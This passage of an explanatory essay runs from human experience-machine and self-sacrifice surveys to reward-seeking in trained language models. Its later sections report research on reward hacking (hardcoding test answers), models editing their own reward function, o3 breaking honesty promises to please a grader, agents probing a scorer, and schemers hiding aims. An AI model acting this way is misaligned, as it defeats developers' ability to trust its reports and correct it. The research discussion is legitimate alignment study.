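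About a third of the students who refused the machine gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as worrying that it would break down. Weijers therefore wrote a new story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. In the story, the reader has tried a machine and knows that it works. The reader must ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and decide what is best for Boris.

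Each detail removes a possible reason for refusing. Boris has no single status quo to prefer, readers have no attachment to his life, and they have less reason to fear a malfunction. Of 77 students, 54.5 per cent chose the machine for him, but the sample is too small to distinguish this result from an even split.

Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, breaks the shift into steps. Rewording Nozick's offer to reduce irrelevant worries raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality added another 12. If only the last step measures status quo bias, the bias explains less than a third of the shift.

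The Boris story is also poor evidence about what people want for themselves. *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, a study by Guido Löhr, mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter, and notes that other researchers have taken such answers as a sign of bias. But someone with a happy marriage can consistently refuse the machine and think that Boris, whose real life has been dull, should enter it.

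Rowland objected that Weijers had made the machine much more enjoyable than reality, since a person can value reality and still think that enough extra happiness outweighs it. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people on an online work platform. Seventy-three chose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

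The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 people said that it made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself. The result doesn't show how much reality mattered to them, because a very slight preference is enough to decide between two equally happy lives.

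### A pill in place of a tank

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared Nozick's machine with a pill that would give people pleasant experiences without a tank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people in their study accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, and 53 per cent accepted the pill. The pill changes how a person feels without giving her false beliefs about the world, so she can take it and still see her real friends.

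This suggests that some people refuse the machine because it would cut them off from the world. A pill is also more familiar than a tank, which may explain part of the increase. The encyclopedia treats the pill as a different choice, between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation.

The pill is closer than the machine to a direct offer of the reward signal, because it produces the good feeling without the events that normally cause it. Nearly half the participants turned it down, even though they would have kept all their friends. They may have wanted to feel sad at funerals, or distrusted a drug.

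These surveys support a weaker conclusion than the one Nozick drew. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists have used such results to deny that people generally prefer reality to the machine. The hedonists are right that many people would give up reality for enough pleasure. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) goes further, adding aversion to risk as a reason why people refuse. But Rowland's participants faced no extra risk in reality or in the machine, and nine out of ten still chose reality. Their choices cast doubt on the claim that everyone cares only about felt experience, but don't show that most people would refuse a much happier life.

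### The people left behind

Some participants refused the machine because of other people. In Löhr's study, one philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son" and another wrote "Gf would be sad". Well-being researchers usually count these answers as failures to follow the instructions, since Nozick said that nobody would need looking after. The answers are more useful as evidence about what people aim at. The man worried about his girlfriend would never see her sadness, and inside the machine he wouldn't remember causing it. Herd would say that he pictures her grief so vividly that he wrongly counts it against his own future reward.

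A later survey by Weijers comes closest to a test. He asked 140 American adults whether they would enter a machine that offered a life vastly more enjoyable than real life, with improved versions of their favourite people. Fifty-eight per cent refused. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so they would never see them again whatever they chose. Only 32 per cent of this group refused.

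Herd could say that the second group had no grieving family to picture, while someone who thinks that people care directly about their families could say the group had nobody left to protect. Weijers emphasises the loss of relationships, since staying in reality no longer meant keeping one's family. The survey can't separate these explanations because it removed the family's grief and company at the same time.

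A third version could separate the effect of the family's grief from the effect of their company. The family would stay in reality but would soon be entirely content without her. If refusals fell to about 32 per cent, most of the change would have come from the grief, whereas if they stayed near 58 per cent, most of it would have come from the company.

The survey would then need to test whether people are put off by a vivid picture of grief or by concern for the people who grieve. Suppose one group reads a detailed account of the family weeping for a day and recovering completely by the next morning. Another group reads one dry sentence saying that the family will feel no grief but will each die five years sooner. The weeping should put more people off if they are swayed by whatever is easiest to picture, whereas the lost years should put more people off if they care about their families'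 welfare.

A larger effect from the weeping wouldn't prove Herd right, because a vivid description could also strengthen direct concern. In Batson's experiments, imagining another person's feelings made people more willing to help. Herd would find it harder to explain a larger effect from the lost years, which give people so little to picture.

Researchers should also ask participants how happy they would expect to be inside the machine and outside it. If someone expects to be much happier inside and still refuses, they haven't miscalculated their own future reward, at least not in any calculation they can report. If nearly everyone who refused expected to be less happy inside, Herd's account would be much more plausible.

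Another of Weijers's results fits the idea that people compare the machine with the life they have. In the first group, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were less likely to refuse the machine, as were those with a keen interest in virtual reality. But Weijers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

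### Who says they would die for a group

Researchers can also ask people about the opposite choice, giving up all future experience for somebody else. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues (2010) did this in *Dying and Killing for One's Group*, using a variant of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram is about to kill several people. In their version, Spanish participants could save a group of fellow Spaniards only by jumping in front of the tram themselves.

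The researchers measured identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group, using pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for the group. They counted participants as fused if they chose the picture in which the group's circle completely contained their own. Fused participants were much more likely than others to say that they would jump. How strongly participants identified with Spain on a standard questionnaire didn't predict their answer.

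Fused participants also said they would die for other Europeans, but not for Americans. This counts against the idea that they only wanted to sound heroic, because dying for an American would sound heroic too. They might still have been imagining the admiration of people at home, which Byrnes would call Approval Reward.

In another of the experiments, participants imagined a fellow Spaniard about to jump to his death to kill a group of terrorists. Fused participants tended to endorse pushing him aside and jumping instead. The terrorists would die either way. Taking his place would save his life but also win the participants the glory, so their answers don't show which they wanted.

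None of the participants was in danger. *Brothers in Arms* (Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, 2014) surveyed people who had been, 179 Libyans who had joined the uprising of 2011. Nearly all felt fused with their families, and nearly all with their battalions. When they had to choose the one group they felt closest to, 45 per cent of the front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 per cent of those who had provided support.

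These men had risked their lives, so their answers are stronger evidence than those of students. But the survey doesn't show that the bond made them fight. Months of shared danger could have produced it, and men with strong bonds may have moved to the front. Fighters who died couldn't be surveyed. A man can also feel at one with his battalion but fight mainly for his own town, or because he would be ashamed to leave.

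### When the money is real

In *What we say and what we do* (Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2012), participants could keep money by letting another person receive painful electric shocks. They kept much more of it when they believed the money and the shocks were real than when they only imagined the choice. When a second study added detail to the imagined choice, including how much money was at stake, people's answers moved closer to what others had really done.

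The trolley story gives very little detail, so some of the Spaniards who said they would jump would probably stand still. If the gap between what people say and what they do is similar for fused people and everyone else, the two groups could still differ in how they act. But the gap has been measured with small sums and brief shocks, and nobody knows whether it is the same size when the choice means death. Some people may even do more than they would predict, since some of the civilians who rescued strangers acted so quickly that they might never have predicted it in a survey.

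Smith made a related objection to surveys about the experience machine, arguing that people filling in a form can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, because people think more clearly about what is good for them when they aren't under pressure. That is a reasonable answer if the question is what makes a life go well, but it doesn't help us learn what people are motivated to do, since pressure and temptation are part of motivation.

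Surveys probably overstate how many people would refuse Nozick's machine. Most people regard a life in the machine as self-indulgent, just as they regard hurting a stranger for money as wrong, so some may say they would refuse because that is the respectable answer. More of them might get in if the machine were real and they had just had a bad year. But a real tank and electrodes could also frighten people who had said they would get in. Letting people try a machine for an afternoon wouldn't settle the matter, because Nozick objected to staying for life, not to short visits, and no experiment could have people make that lifelong choice and then let them leave.

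## What the human case shows about trained AI systems

Turner was mainly interested in AI systems, but in *Reward is not the optimization target* he used people as evidence because they too learn from reward. A large language model is first trained to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Its developers then give it tasks, such as writing a program, and an automated grader scores each attempt. The score is the model's reward signal, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored highly. If high scores became the model's goal in themselves, it might cheat whenever that would raise its score, or try to take control of the grader.

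### Two predictions from the same people

Turner reasons that people learn from reward but mostly care about other things, such as dogs, so an AI system that learns from reward may do the same. But some people do value reward for its own sake, and if Herd is right that better planners pursue reward more strictly, an AI system that plans better than any person should pursue it even more strictly than they do.

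Turner and Christiano disagreed about how much the human case shows. It supports Turner's view only if people would probably have turned out differently in a world where reward learning usually produces reward-seekers. Turner guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that people in such a world would still care about real things. Christiano thought the chance was fairly high, because evolution could have chosen an unusual kind of reward learning or added other mechanisms to it.

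Suppose someone gives Turner's view a 50 per cent chance and is certain that people would care about real things if it were true. Turner's guess implies that the human case should raise her confidence in the view to 83 per cent. Christiano thought the human case should change the odds by less than 10 per cent, which would raise her confidence to no more than about 52 per cent.

Someone else in the discussion asked whether a parent who cared only about rewarding feelings would die for a child. Turner thought such a parent probably wouldn't. He accepted that this weakened his argument somewhat, because evolution may have had a special reason to make parents care about their children and not just about the feelings. Self-sacrifice may therefore be a poor guide to AI systems, since developers don't select language models for parental self-sacrifice.

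### Where the analogy could fail

A person gets reward from many sources, which the brain may never add up. A language model typically gets a single score for each attempt. That could make the score easier to pursue, because guessing what will score well is useful on every task. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that if a system is trained on both mazes and sonnets, thoughts about reward could be strengthened by both, while maze-solving habits are strengthened only by mazes. He added that training equally favours a system that simply does the tasks. People also have rewards that can compete with a shortcut, such as Approval Reward, and a model has nothing similar unless its training provides it.

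People can also avoid rewards they have never tried, as Byrnes does with cigarettes, but a model doesn't choose its training tasks and may attempt them millions of times. Suppose a model finds a way to fool the grader by chance once in every 100,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of having found the trick. After a million, it would have found it about ten times, and each time, training would have made the model more likely to repeat it. Turner's point that real learners explore too little to find every reward is therefore less reassuring for AI. But training might strengthen only that trick, without making the model pursue high scores in general.

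People can't directly raise the reward their brains give for eating broccoli, but a model that can run code might be able to change the software that computes its reward. People may refrain from wireheading partly because they rarely have the chance, in which case we can learn little from their restraint about a model that does. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, gradually nudged the model towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This suggests that the model had little tendency to do it, but training can strengthen even a rare action if it is rewarded.

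Pretraining may be the most important difference, because a language model has read about reward before it receives any, whereas a child loves her friends long before she hears about reward circuits. The model resembles the child who had both ideas in mind when she ate her first candy, so the idea of reward can begin to motivate it as soon as it starts receiving reward.

In December 2025, Turner withdrew his argument that a system is unlikely to become a reward-seeker because it doesn't know about reward early in training. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. One of his reasons is that a model may have read that clever AIs pursue reward, conclude that it is one, and act the same way. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the general point that what a model learns can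 depend on the strategies it happens to try first.

A language model has less direct access to its reward than a person, who can at least notice pleasure. The model's input during training ordinarily doesn't include its scores, so it has to infer what led to them.

### Exploiting a score without aiming at it

Language models often cheat. For example, a model asked to write a program may simply insert the answers that the grader's tests expect. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can look like proof that the model is trying to get reward.

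In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect score leads to poor performance by the true standard. A score is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of what the developers want. Suppose a program written to solve the general problem passes eight of ten tests, while a list of memorised answers passes all ten but is useless for anything else. Switching to the list raises the score and makes the result worse, so the score is hackable by this definition, which doesn't mention the model's aims.

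Turner (2025) accepts that models often find unintended ways to score well, but denies that this shows them trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. As with sweeteners, a gap between what triggers reward and what the designer wanted doesn't show what the learner is aiming at.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is trying to maximise reward either. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI agents that attacked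 the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Turner predicts that standard training won't by itself produce a system that, in more than 70 per cent of varied tests, chooses a larger reward signal over completing the task. The prediction fails only if the system also tries to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A model that aimed only to pass its tests, and never tried to influence the score directly, could do a lot of harm without meeting this demanding standard.

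### Which motives survive training

The "behavioral selection model", published in December 2025, starts from the idea that training tends to keep whatever patterns of thought cause themselves to be kept. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that should do well:

- **Fitness-seekers** ultimately want to influence the AI's behaviour once it is in use, or want something that leads to this, such as reward.
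- **Schemers** want that influence as a means to long-term power.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives, such as flattering the user and passing a certain kind of test, that together earn high scores.

All three can behave identically in training but would behave differently in new situations. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue a strategy very different from anything in its training.

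Most people seem to have a patchwork of separate desires, for things like food, friends and respect, rather than a single drive to maximise reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* attributes much of human motivation to culture, and predicts that AI motives will change in a similar way once systems can remember more and communicate better. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of reflection, which could matter most. So even a correct account of the motives that training produces might not predict what an AI system will want later.

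Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that reward is only one of several things a trained AI system might seek. The system might want a high score for the whole attempt, or only the reward that follows its current action. These motives lead to the same behaviour when the system gets a single score at the end, as language models usually do. The system might instead want its developers to deploy it, even if it has to give up reward now.

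Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that resembles the imaginary offers made to people. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside a sealed-off computer system, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants reward now should accept, even if it expects to be withdrawn afterwards, although it may not believe the offer. A system that wants to stay in use should refuse, because accepting would show the developers that it can't be trusted.

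An AI's refusal is therefore as ambiguous as a person's refusal of heroin. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep training against systems that accept the offer, they may end up with one that refuses only because it has learned to distrust the offer, or one that seeks influence and hides that aim.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, from March 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to work out when training should favour thinking about reward. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Its expected reward is

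p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it doesn't. Training raises p whenever a is greater than b. Both a and b also improve with practice, and each can eventually reach the maximum.

Suppose p is 0.001, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. Thinking about reward works better, but the system does it only once in a thousand attempts, so almost all its practice improves b. If b reaches 0.6 while p is still small and a has hardly changed, thinking about reward loses its advantage and stays rare. On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and ordinary skill improves slowly. It can also become dominant without an initial advantage if skill at reward-seeking improves fast enough.

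Training on many tasks favours reward-seeking when lessons about reward carry over from one task to another and ordinary skills don't. For example, learning what one grader rewards may help with the next grader, but a trick for sorting lists doesn't help with writing poems. Each new task then strengthens reward-seeking, which becomes dominant above a certain number of tasks.

The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks this requires. Each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the number of tasks by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 3, a system that initially thought about reward once in every 100,000 attempts would need nine times as many tasks as one that initially did so once in every 1,000.

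The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 different tasks. The simulations assumed that thinking about reward helps on average and that it carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The result depends mostly on these assumptions, and *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to test them. In the comments, one reader objected that reward-seeking may not be worthwhile if it depends on ordinary skill anyway. For example, a system that knows its grader rewards working code still has to know how to write it.

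The toy model also suggests why people might be a poor guide to language models. Thinking about dopamine doesn't help anyone cook or make friends, so a is probably no higher than b for most human activities. People also learn about reward circuits late, if at all, so p starts close to zero. A language model may well score higher by working out how the grader will check its answer, and it knows about graders from the start. Reward-seeking could then be rare in people and common in language models, even if both learned the same way.

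### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

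Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version depended far more on what it believed the grader's preferences were. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or developers. Its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less, so the later versions probably weren't just more easily influenced by any documents they had read.

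The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others, and safety training might have changed it. Training a model to cheat also seems to increase its sensitivity to graders in general. OpenAI's ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86.

This method doesn't rely on the model's account of its reasons. On separate tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent. Reading their reasoning alone would therefore probably have missed some cases.

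Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose. The closest equivalent in people is aiming at the conditions for reward, because the grader's approval is the event that normally produces the high score. The later version of o3 broke its promise to finish a task but didn't try to change the score itself, so the result doesn't contradict Turner's prediction. But it counts against expecting a model to care about the people it works for merely because reward has taught people to care about their friends.

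To test whether a trained model aims at its reward signal, researchers could teach it that a certain command records a perfect score without any grader seeing its work, then let it choose between running that command and submitting an answer that the grader would approve but that would earn no recorded score. A model that aims at approval should submit the answer, while one that aims at the signal should run the command.
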